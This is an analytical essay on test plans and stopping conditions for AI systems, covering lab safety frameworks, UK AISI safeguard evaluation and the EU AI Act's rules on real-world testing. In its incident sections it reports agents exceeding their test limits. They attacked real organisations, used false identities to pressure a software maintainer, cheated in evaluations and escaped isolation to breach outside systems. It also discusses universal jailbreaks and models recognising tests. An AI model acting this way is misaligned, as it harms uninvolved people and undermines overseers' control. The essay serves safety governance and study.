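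Both parts of this rule rely heavily on judgement. Two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model gives "meaningful" help or whether the company has reduced the risk "sufficiently". Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds in its framework as more flexible while the science is still developing. xAI and Magic rely more on benchmark scores, which outsiders can check more easily but which measure the danger only indirectly. A sensible compromise would be to let a score trigger a closer examination and leave the final classification to experts.

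OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards. Company leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

A threshold has no effect if testers fail to find the capability that should trigger it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a completed task sets a lower bound on what a model can do. A failed task proves little, because the testers may have used a poor prompt or not given the model a useful tool. A score of 60% on a set of cybersecurity questions predicts the score on similar questions, but is a much weaker guide to how the model would perform on a real network.

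Evaluators therefore try to draw out the most a model can do, which they call capability elicitation. *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators, warns that tests without elicitation can seriously underestimate a model. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and blocs. Elicitation may mean better prompts, more tools and fewer filters, so evaluators who want to measure danger realistically may test the model under riskier conditions than any customer would get.

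### Five steps for judging a safeguard

If a company may release a dangerous model once its safeguards are sufficient, somebody has to decide what counts as sufficient. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, proposed a procedure in February 2025. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* deals with misuse, such as a user who wants help with a cyberattack, and has five steps:

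1. State the requirement. A policy that users may not attack computers with the model becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. The developer adds which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.
2. Plan the safeguards. Some stop the model from giving harmful help, some keep attackers from using it at all, and others keep these protections working over time.
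3. Gather evidence that they work, for instance by paying experts to try to defeat them. Outsiders should collect some of the evidence or assess it.
4. Schedule regular reassessments, because attackers find new methods.
5. Justify the conclusion that the safeguards meet the requirement and will go on meeting it, and let outsiders criticise the justification.

The developer has to describe the attacker before gathering evidence, because whether a test result is adequate depends on how many times the attacker can try. Suppose experts make 300 attempts to get forbidden help and all of them fail. By the rule of three, the true success rate is probably no more than 1%. That would be adequate against someone who tries once. But if each attempt did have a 1% chance, an attacker who tried 300 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer closed an account after five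 suspicious attempts, the attacker's chance would fall to about 5% per account, and the protection would then depend on how hard it is to open another account. Attackers who shared a working method would succeed more often.

In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. These are inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests. A developer with evidence from January would have had to reassess its safeguards with new tests. The five steps become a stopping condition only if the developer also writes down which result would require taking the model offline, and how quickly.

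### July 2026: an evaluation that reached real people

AISI tests models' hacking skills on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. On 25 July 2026 it began comparing a new range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. Each agent had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

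AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, says that in 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but in several cases this was because an alert person intervened, and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

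The overall rate of 8% conceals large differences between the models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

These percentages describe one unusual set-up and should not be read as rates for ordinary use. The runs were also not independent. Most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent, which left accounts and instructions in public places where later agents found and used them. Treating each run as a fresh start requires that nothing from one run survives into the next, which AISI could not ensure on the open internet.

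OpenAI (2026), in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, reports that the prompt identified the simulated networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of bounds. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. But it did not tell them what else they could or couldn't do online, and it did not specifically tell them to avoid deceiving people. AISI had not clearly needed such instructions with earlier models that had been through alignment training, which is meant to make a model pursue the aims its developers intend.

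An explicit prohibition would probably have helped, but, as with the refund agent's $200 limit, a software restriction would have been stronger. Network software could have allowed downloads only from approved sites. That would also have capped the harm the agents could do, whereas nobody can calculate the most harm a capable hacking agent could do with access to the whole internet.

In a number of runs, AISI had also misconfigured the prompt, so the agent wrongly concluded that no solution existed within the rules. This may have pushed agents towards forbidden routes, but it is only a partial explanation, since agents with all the necessary instructions sometimes behaved the same way. Evaluators can prevent such misconfigurations by requiring that, before the test starts, someone has solved the task by the intended route in exactly the configuration the agent will receive.

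This evaluation had no dedicated live monitoring. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, up to three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began. Within an hour of finding out, staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines. If someone had watched Mythos 5 live and stopped its runs at the first unsanctioned action, its testing would have ended after roughly five runs instead of 43, assuming one run at a time and a steady rate.

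AISI had accepted open internet access when models were weaker, and by its own account it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Results from the weaker models in this exercise would not have exposed the problem, because 44 clean runs can rule out only misbehaviour rates above about 7%, and only for the models tested. AISI did have another warning on 21 July, four days before the exercise began, when it reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating inside a simulation is very different from deceiving a stranger, but it showed that agents under test would depart from the intended route. A practical remedy is to let permissions expire, so that each new model needs fresh approval for internet access.

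AISI does not yet know exactly when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and its early findings are mixed. The answer matters a great deal for judging the model, because attacking people it believes are fictional is less alarming than attacking people it knows are real. It matters less for designing the test, because the maintainer had not agreed to take part and needed the same protection either way.

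### What AISI required before it resumed

After the incident AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and named three changes to make before restarting them:

- It would tighten control of internet access, and whoever wanted access for an evaluation would have to justify it. AISI already controlled network access closely in its other evaluations.
- It would monitor evaluations as they ran, with the means to flag or block actions outside the scope.
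- It would redesign evaluations on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and check that each task is correctly specified and solvable.

*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 1 October 2026) reports that AISI had made all three changes and could resume most of its evaluations. The work took about two months, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and AISI described it as a first phase.

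These conditions for resuming tests were reasonable because each addressed an identified cause. But as AISI stated them in August, they specified what to build and not how well it had to work. A real-time monitor can still miss half the actions it should flag. AISI could have required the new monitor to flag all 19 recorded actions when staff replayed them on a closed network, and to catch most of a new set that its builders hadn't seen. An outsider could have checked whether the monitor met that standard. AISI said it would ask METR to independently review the incident, which would be a good occasion to set such a standard.

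Simulations can replace some tests on the open internet. On 28 September AISI published an evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on simulated software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The evaluators found this without putting real maintainers at risk. However, a model may behave differently in a simulation if it recognises that it is being tested.

### Irregular's misconfigured tests

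Irregular is a contractor that tests models' hacking abilities for several large AI companies. In one of its evaluations, a model played the accomplice of a malicious employee who wanted data from a fictional company. The engineers had checked that the company's name did not belong to anyone, but they overlooked a little-known real website. The test environment was also connected to the internet by mistake. In a few runs, models mistook the real site for part of the exercise and broke into it. One model reached a different site with a similar name.

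The two cases failed in nearly opposite ways.

| | AISI | Irregular |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Deliberate | Accidental |
| What the agents knew about it | That they had it, but not how they could use it | According to OpenAI, that they did not have it |
| Intended limit | The simulated networks | The simulated company |
| What went wrong at the limit | Agents crossed it to complete the task | Models mistook a real site for the simulated one |
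| Number of affected runs | 10 of 122 | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations |

Telling the models that they had no internet access may have made matters worse. A model that relies on that statement has good reason to treat anything it can reach as part of the simulation. The better safeguard is to have software inside the test environment try to contact an outside address before each run, and to start the run only if the attempt fails.

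Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains why its staff did not notice the incidents sooner. They typically have 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. The agents are supposed to behave like attackers, so ordinary security software raises alarms about their legitimate work too. The incidents usually came late in a simulation, after hundreds of steps. At a rate of one in 10,000, staff who read 1,000 randomly chosen records in full would miss every case about 90% of the time. Irregular is expanding manual review, which may help explain unexpected behaviour but is a poor way to find anything so rare. An alert on every connection to an outside address would have been much more effective, because a properly isolated test should make no such connections.

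Irregular now intends to recheck the domain names in its scenarios before each run, because people constantly register new ones. It could avoid the problem by using names that end in ".test", which internet standards reserve so that they never lead to a real site, but a model might notice the ending. Irregular similarly argues that real attackers use the internet, so a scenario without internet access may understate what a model could do for them. This is true, but evaluators can allow for the lost realism when they interpret the result, whereas a failure of isolation harms people who don't know about the test.

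The contractor and its customers may also have misunderstood each other. Irregular promises a clearer process for agreeing on each test's set-up and assumptions. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would review how it works with outside testers, including how they identify high-risk evaluations, agree on scope, decide on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, isolate the test, handle credentials, monitor the agents, decide when to stop, and report incidents. Together, these topics make up a fairly complete test plan. Published guidance did not provide such a plan, because the International Network's guide leaves tests of agents and the configuration of their closed environments to other documents.

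### What OpenAI asks for at each phase

OpenAI's own testing had failed too. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026), OpenAI acknowledges that models in an internal cyber evaluation got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As at AISI, the precautions had not kept up with the model's capabilities. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

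OpenAI has since made that monitoring compulsory whenever it trains a model at least as capable as Sol with reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. That is far better than three days, but an agent can do a lot in half an hour, so the monitoring works best with a barrier that contains the agent in the meantime.

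In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, proposing that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. Ideally this would be a safety case like those that manufacturers of automated vehicles prepare in California. OpenAI calls that an aspiration, because new capabilities emerge in ways that make AI harder to analyse than an aircraft or a nuclear plant. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) tie a safety case to a given context, so an argument that a model is safe to train in a sealed environment does not cover giving it to employees or the public.

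卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes OpenAI's rules for approving and pausing training runs. The documentation must cover the model's alignment training, containment and monitoring. Another team member then looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the people who want to train the model must answer. The reviewers include a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. It also pauses if a new finding, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case. OpenAI was still introducing these rules internally when it published them.

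The veto follows the principle that stopping should be easier than continuing. The dissenting report helps offset a team's attachment to its own project. It would help to publish how often these reports change a plan, because a dissenter who never prevails will soon stop trying hard. The reviewers are all executives of the company that wants the model. Auditors and a board committee can examine the documentation, but management keeps the veto.

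In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* grouped the company's safeguards into three phases. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training runs without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects a model reaching the internet. The table combines these phases with the September guidelines and the Preparedness Framework.

| Phase | What OpenAI asks for | What holds the model back or stops it |
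|---|---|---|
| Training | Safety documentation, a dissenting report, and a closed environment with no internet access | A reviewer's veto, an unanswered priority alert, or a sign that the model has reached the internet |
| Internal use | Tests of the model's alignment and close monitoring of its behaviour | For long-running agents, a monitor that can pause a session |
| Release | Protection against misuse and misalignment among large numbers of users | A High or Critical capability without sufficient safeguards |

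Internal use deserves stricter conditions than its place between training and release might suggest, because employees may give a model access to code, computing power and confidential data that no customer's agent would have. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026 on the company's legal obligations, covers models in internal use only where they might circumvent oversight. But AISI concluded from the summer's incidents that agents with privileged access can cause harm before release if they exceed their authority.

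METR finds that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both set conditions for halting development as well as deployment, and that both specify when they will evaluate their models. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework also has separate thresholds for misalignment, in addition to those for misuse and automated AI research. The misalignment thresholds are useful because AISI's agents did harmful things that no user had asked for, which a framework limited to malicious users would not have covered.

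### The dispute over gradual release

Developers often release a model to a small group first and then to more people, correcting problems as they appear. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. In an update before the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) named it a foundation of its Preparedness Framework, alongside scientific assessment and continuous refinement.

Supporters of learning from deployment argue that it reveals problems tests miss, and OpenAI's experience supports them. The company's evaluations did not detect the flattery in the GPT-4o update, and limited internal use revealed that a long-running model tended to get around restrictions. Use also exposes rare failures. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations has a 1% chance of appearing in a laboratory test of 10,000 conversations, but a 95% chance of appearing in three million.

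By the same calculation, those three million conversations would harm three people on average, while a release that covered 100 million would harm about 100. After the first few million, the developer would learn little that it could not already have known. The argument from use therefore supports a small release with careful observation much better than a large one. It also depends on someone recognising the failure, which did not happen when OpenAI tried the GPT-4o update on a small group of users.

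The main objection to gradual release is that it puts people at risk who never agreed to it. People who try an experimental chatbot have made some kind of choice, though few know what the developer's tests did not settle, but someone whose employer suffers a cyberattack planned with the chatbot's help has not. In a drug trial, participants give informed consent and outsiders approve the protocol, whereas an AI developer usually decides alone how large each step of a release will be, and it profits from taking the next one. Defenders can reply that holding a model back also harms people, such as the owners of software whose flaws a capable model would have found. That is a fair point, but it justifies giving the model to people who repair software before giving it to everyone.

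The two sides agree on more than their argument suggests. Years before these incidents, the blogger thezvi argued in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that no testers, however skilled, can draw out a model's full capabilities as internet users will after release. A defender of gradual release concludes that developers must release a model to learn about it. thezvi concluded that developers should assume others will get more out of the model than they did, and set their thresholds accordingly. Which conclusion is right depends on whether the developer can reverse the harm. A developer can correct a chatbot's flattery after a few thousand people have seen it, but once someone has built a weapon with a model's help, a correction comes too late. A developer also can't take back a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to copy.

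A margin below the threshold is therefore the better response to uncertainty about the gravest capabilities, while a small, closely watched release is better for ordinary faults. Anthropic took the cautious course with Claude Mythos in 2026, judging it too dangerous for public release because it could find serious software flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But testing an unreleased model can still affect the public. Three months after AISI first evaluated a Mythos model, a later version in a government laboratory sent messages to strangers.

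## What the law requires of a test plan

AI labs mostly decide for themselves what their test plans contain. In the European Union, however, Article 60 of the AI Act requires a written plan, official approval, consent and supervision when companies test certain AI systems on real people. It does not set an error rate or a number of injuries at which a test must stop.

The retailer's refund agent would not need any of this, because Article 60 covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The Act's high-risk list includes recruitment but not paying refunds. Suppose a software firm has built a system that ranks job applicants and wants to try it for a few months at an employer in Belgium.

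### Which tests need approval

The amended *Article 60* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking and policing. It also covers high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The EU added these products in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026).

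Article 60 applies to the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider may run the test with a partner, such as the Belgian employer, but only before the system goes on sale or into service. A hospital that tries out a product already on the market is not running an Article 60 test, even if its patients face the same risks.

A provider that meets the conditions can test a system that does not yet comply with the Act, because the test doesn't count as putting the system on the market. It risks losing this protection if it breaks the conditions. Other laws still apply, so a medical device may also need permission for a clinical investigation, and an ethics committee may have to review the study.

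### The plan and its approval

The Act defines the plan as a document that covers the test's objectives, methods, places, participants, duration, monitoring and organisation. These correspond to about half of the ten parts of a complete plan. The definition does not include hazards, entry conditions, stopping conditions or resume conditions.

The European Commission is supposed to specify the details of test plans in an implementing act, a binding regulation that sets rules for carrying out a law. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have adopted one. That act would be the obvious place to require a stopping level in every plan.

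The firm sends its plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in each country where it will test. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval without an answer. A test can therefore begin without any official having read the plan. A firm that gets no answer should find an outside reviewer, and should not present the lack of an answer to the employer as evidence of safety.

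The firm must also register the test in an EU database. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 9 Information to be submitted upon the registration*, a law firm's copy of the relevant annex, lists the contents of the entry, including an identification number for the test, the provider's contact details, a summary of the plan and any suspension. Only the authorities and the Commission can see the entry unless the firm agrees to make it public. Without that agreement, a rejected job applicant can't check whether the firm has raised its error limit, whereas anyone can look up a registered drug trial and see whether its main outcome has changed.

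### What the conditions leave to the tester

The table applies the main conditions to the recruitment test.

| Condition | What the law requires | What the firm still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | At most six months, plus six more if the firm notifies the authority beforehand and explains why | How many applicants the system may rank in that time |
| Consent | Informed consent before anyone takes part | How to describe the risks, and what happens to people who refuse |
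| Vulnerable people | Appropriate protection for people who are vulnerable because of age or disability | Which protections, and how to recognise who needs them |
| Oversight | Supervisors with suitable qualifications, training and authority | How many supervisors, how many rankings they check, and whether any are independent |
| Outputs | Rankings that people can "effectively" reverse and disregard | How long the employer waits before acting on a ranking |
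| Serious incident | A report to the authority and immediate mitigation, or else suspension or termination | What counts as enough mitigation |
| Recall | A procedure for promptly recalling the system after termination | How fast "promptly" is |

The time limit does not cap the number of people exposed to the test. If the system ranks 200 applicants each working day, it will rank about 25,000 people in six months and 50,000 in a year. The firm could meet every condition in the table without starting with a small group.

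Consent is difficult in recruitment. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* requires people to consent freely, after receiving clear information about the nature of the test and any "possible inconvenience". Springlex's *Article 61 Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions* (2024) adds the conditions of the test and its expected duration. The EU's rules for clinical investigations of medical devices include risks as well as inconveniences. The firm should tell applicants about both, including the risk that the system may rank a good candidate too low.

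An applicant who fears that refusing will cost them the job has not consented freely, so the employer would have to offer an equally good way to apply without the system. Participants may also leave the test at any time without giving a reason. But people who refuse still compete for the same job against candidates whom the system has ranked highly. The Act requires consent only from participants, so it does not protect applicants who refuse and lose the job to one of these candidates. The police can test a system without participants' consent if asking them would make the test impossible, provided neither the test nor its outcome has any negative effect on them.

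The requirement that people can reverse and disregard the system's outputs may be the strictest. An employer can ignore a ranking until it has invited candidates to interview, but once it has filled the job, it can't easily give a wrongly rejected candidate another chance. The firm could therefore have the employer hold every rejection for two weeks while a recruiter re-examines a sample. The wording is harder to apply in medicine, where a doctor can disregard a mistaken all-clear but can't undo months of tumour growth. The test is lawful if the condition covers only the output, but many medical tests would be impossible if it also covers the consequences. Although the broader reading would protect people better, the narrower one fits the text more closely, because the condition mentions predictions, recommendations and decisions, not their effects.

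### When the test has to stop

A serious incident under the Act includes a death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report it and adopt "immediate mitigation measures". It must suspend the test until it has mitigated the problem, or end the test, only if it fails to adopt those measures. European drug trials in healthy volunteers are stricter, because dosing stops after one serious reaction that may be due to the drug, before the case is discussed.

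Ordinary errors may not trigger this duty. If the system wrongly puts one in ten qualified applicants at the bottom of the list, without discriminating against any group, there may be no serious incident to report, however long the test lasts.

The firm can fill this gap by setting its own threshold. Suppose recruiters re-examine 100 rejected applications, and the firm would tolerate a wrongful rejection rate of 2% but not 8%. A rule to stop the test at five wrongful rejections would stop it about 5% of the time if the system's true rate were 2%, and about 90% of the time if it were 8%.

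Writing that rule into the plan gives it legal force, because Article 60 allows testing only in accordance with the plan. If the firm continued testing after the fifth wrongful rejection, it would be breaking the conditions of the test. But this also gives firms a reason to stay vague. An authority can easily show that a firm ignored a limit of five, but it can't easily show that a firm failed to "monitor for significant problems". If the Commission required every firm to set a number, careful firms would no longer be at a disadvantage for setting one.

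Authorities can also suspend or end a test, or order changes to any aspect of it, after a serious incident or if they have other grounds to think the firm is not meeting the conditions, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 76 Supervision of Testing in Real World Conditions*. They can act on information from any third party, which could be a rejected applicant or one of the firm's engineers, and they can inspect without warning. These powers matter because a regulator that hears only from the company may miss the most important fact, as California's did after the Cruise crash.

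An authority's decision applies only in its own country. If the Belgian authority suspends the recruitment test, it must send its reasons to the other countries where the firm has tested the system, but a test in France can continue until the French authority acts.

### Vehicles and machinery

Cars, aircraft, trains and ships' equipment have their own EU safety laws, and most of the AI Act does not apply to them directly. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery into this group, which is Section B of the Act's Annex I. It also added *Article 60a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), which lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in these products. A state that allows them must adopt a framework of rules and notify the Commission before putting it into effect.

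The provider and the authority must agree on the plan, and silence does not count as agreement. The framework must also include Article 60's rules on duration, consent, oversight, incidents and liability. It may omit the rule that people must be able to reverse and disregard the system's outputs.

That omission is understandable, because the effects of a car's failure to brake can't be reversed, but it leaves the tests most likely to injure bystanders without the main protection against irreversible harm. Testers also don't need pedestrians' consent, because pedestrians are not participants. The frameworks must ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, which leaves each country to decide whether to require anything as concrete as California's test mileage. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission briefed member states in November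 on national testing frameworks for autonomous vehicles.

### Regulatory sandboxes

A company can also test under closer supervision in a regulatory sandbox, where it develops and tries out a system under a plan agreed with an authority. This kind of sandbox is a legal arrangement, not the closed computer environment in which labs run their agents. If the project involves a real-world test, the sandbox plan includes the test plan.

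The company gets advice on how to comply. It faces no administrative fines under the Act if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, but it remains liable for any damage. The authority can suspend the testing if a significant risk cannot be mitigated. It may also waive Article 60's six-month limit and, more surprisingly, its requirement to protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. An authority that waives this protection should have to publish its reasons.

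The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warned in April that companies might choose countries with less strict sandboxes. The Commission has since adopted common rules to limit such differences. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a Norwegian record of EU legislation, dates the rules to 10 November 2026 and reproduces their preamble. The preamble calls for the same selection criteria and templates across the EU, and for sandbox plans that specify the safeguards for managing risk. It also makes clear that leaving a sandbox is not approval to sell the system, which is sensible because a company could complete a sandbox project with disappointing results.

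Some sandboxes also exempt companies from rules, as Utah did for Doctronic's prescription renewals. On 4 December, EU governments agreed on principles for all kinds of sandboxes, which can include temporary exemptions, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026).

### When the European rules take effect

The testing rules apply well before most of the duties that the tests are meant to check.

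| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Articles 60 and 60a |
| 10 November 2026 | The Commission adopts its rules on sandboxes |
| 2 August 2027 | Every member state must have access to a working national sandbox |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions* confirms the starting date for Article 60, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* gives the same date for the provisions added in 2026.

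This order creates an odd incentive to skip testing. Until December 2027, the software firm could sell its ranking system untested without meeting any of the high-risk duties. A system sold before then stays exempt unless its design later changes significantly, with an exception for systems intended for public authorities. But a cautious firm that tests first needs an approved plan and everyone's consent. The rules that classify systems as high-risk also start on the later dates, so a firm could argue that Article 60 does not yet apply to any system.

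Testers also lack official measures for judging whether a system is good enough. An Article 60 test is supposed to show whether a system meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy and human oversight. But only one of the technical standards that should spell out these requirements, the one on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

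### Medical AI in the United States and Britain

American law has regulated such tests for longer. A company that wants to study an unapproved medical device in patients needs an investigational device exemption. If the device poses a significant risk, the company must apply to the FDA and also get approval from an institutional review board, which is an ethics committee. The FDA's part works much as under Article 60, in that the study can begin 30 days after the agency receives the application unless it objects. But the review board must explicitly approve the study, so at least one outside group has read the plan.

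The American rules are more specific than Article 60 in several ways. The plan must analyse the risks to patients and state how many will take part, which limits how many people are exposed. If the sponsor decides that an unexpected harm poses an unreasonable risk, it must end the affected part of the study within five working days of that decision and within 15 working days of first hearing about the harm. It can't resume a study of a significant-risk device without new approval from the FDA and the board. Under Article 60, when the provider itself suspends a test, it can resume once it has mitigated the problem. Neither law sets a numerical threshold for stopping, and under both, the company is the first to judge how serious the problem is.

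Few AI devices seem to reach American patients by this route. Only a small share of those cleared for sale have a known link to a registered prospective trial, which enrols patients and follows them over time, although some companies may have run trials without registering them. Most AI devices get clearance by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a product already on sale, often using stored scans. Many devices may therefore have first been used in patient care after clearance, when the exemption's safeguards no longer applied.

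In Britain, the MHRA runs a sandbox for medical AI called the AI Airlock, whose second phase lasted from April 2025 to May 2026. Companies bring products that are hard to fit into the existing rules and work with the regulator to determine what evidence should be required for them. This work could improve the entry conditions for later tests. Taking part does not mean a product is approved, and the Airlock does not impose stopping conditions on companies outside it.

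### Agents that no regime covers

A lab's test of a general-purpose agent can fall outside all these rules. The agent isn't a medical device or a vehicle, and writing code or searching the web isn't in itself a high-risk use. The AI Act's definition of real-world testing also assumes that a provider deliberately tries a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to check whether it complies with the Act. An evaluation like AISI's in July 2026 fits that definition poorly, because AISI was measuring how dangerous its agents were and meant them to attack only simulated networks. Article 60 would not have protected a European in the position of the software maintainer whom one agent pressured.

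Laws on hacking, data protection and negligence still apply, but mostly after harm has occurred. The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models require providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks and to report serious incidents, but not to get an authority's approval before starting a risky evaluation.

Even the reach of those duties is disputed. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. According to Uuk, the Commission asked both companies the following month how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. These questions are useful, but they come after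 the incidents. Another weakness, according to an open letter that Uuk summarises, is that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power.

The Digital Omnibus offers a partial remedy by letting the EU's AI Office set up a sandbox for systems whose provider also built the underlying model. A lab could use the sandbox to agree a plan for its agent, with network restrictions and a stopping condition. But the AI Office doesn't have to create the sandbox, and labs don't have to use it.

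Britain has debated a stronger measure, compulsory testing before release. AISI's access to unreleased models began with voluntary agreements, which a company can decline or limit. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 the government had not published a bill. By then, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed a campaign for one. Supporters argue that the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer. Opponents fear that compulsory testing would delay useful products and drive developers abroad.

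Supporters of a legal duty to test before release have the better case when it comes to the most dangerous capabilities, because one company's refusal to test could put everyone at risk. But that duty would not have prevented the incidents of July 2026, which happened during tests. The law would also have to set conditions for evaluators, including who approves internet access and which event ends a run.

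## What a plan cannot foresee

A company can follow its test plan exactly and still hurt people. The test may cause a harm that nobody listed, or one that appears months later or affects someone outside the test. The system may change halfway through. A model may also have passed its entry tests only because it recognised them as tests. Better planning helps a good deal with late harms and changing systems, and it can limit the damage from unforeseen harms. However, evaluators do not yet have a test they can be sure a capable model won't recognise.

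### Harms that nobody listed

Suppose a customer tells the refund agent that a heater has stopped working. To check whether the policy covers the fault, the agent asks the customer to unscrew the back and photograph the wiring. If the refund decision is correct, the reviewers count no error, even though the customer could get an electric shock. A general-purpose model can discuss anything a customer brings up, and no hazard list covers every possible topic.

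In 1980 David Collingridge described the underlying problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can still change it easily but don't know what effects it will have. By the time they know, it may be too entrenched to change easily. The retailer would reach that point if it laid off its refund staff after a successful year, because pausing the AI system would then leave nobody to handle refunds.

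The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) argues in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* that surprises will remain however hard people try to predict effects earlier, as many responses to the dilemma do. Prediction can also draw attention away from likelier problems, as he says happened in nanotechnology with "grey goo", a scenario in which self-copying nanorobots consume the planet. He prefers to treat a new technology as an experiment on society that starts small, so that people can watch its effects and correct it. He borrows here from Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that efforts to prevent expected risks often weaken the ability to cope with unexpected ones.

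Van de Poel adapts the principles of medical research ethics into sixteen conditions for such experiments. The table groups them and applies them to the refund test.

| Principle | Conditions | In the refund test |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Try other reasonable ways of learning about the risks first; monitor the risks while protecting privacy; be able and willing to adapt or stop; contain risks as far as is reasonable; scale up deliberately; stay flexible and avoid lock-in; don't undermine resilience | A silent run, daily reviews, a cap of 300 requests, and enough staff to take over every refund |
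| Doing good | Have reason to expect social benefits; settle who sets up, runs, monitors, evaluates, adapts and stops the experiment | Faster refunds, and a named payments manager |
| Respecting autonomy | Inform the people affected; obtain approval from democratically legitimate bodies; let the people affected influence the experiment; let them withdraw | A notice to customers and the choice of a human, but no public approval |
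| Justice | Exclude vulnerable people, protect them further or make sure they particularly benefit; share hazards and benefits fairly; make harm reversible or compensate for it | Staff handle requests in barely tested languages, and the retailer compensates customers it wrongly refused |

Public approval replaces individual consent because identifying everyone a technology may affect is often impossible, and because requiring consent would give each of those people a veto. This reasoning suits robotaxis better than refunds, since the retailer knows its customers and can ask for their consent. Van de Poel accepts that strong moral reasons can override any of the conditions, and he does not intend them as a checklist.

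Testers learn little from small experiments about harms that take decades to appear. After more than fifty years of nuclear power, for example, engineers have plenty of experience running reactors but very little experience storing waste for up to 10,000 years.

For surprises that appear sooner, the best reply is a catch-all pause. The retailer might write:

> If the agent affects a person, an account or another system in a way this plan does not list, anyone who sees it happen cuts off the agent's access at once. The agent stays off until the payments manager and an internal auditor have added the event to the list, with its own safeguard and limit.

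The auditor is there because the team will be tempted to classify a surprise as a familiar error with a higher limit. When in doubt, staff should treat the event as unlisted. The resulting pauses are manageable in a small stage of testing, but a service with millions of customers would stop constantly, so its rule should cover only unlisted events that harm someone.

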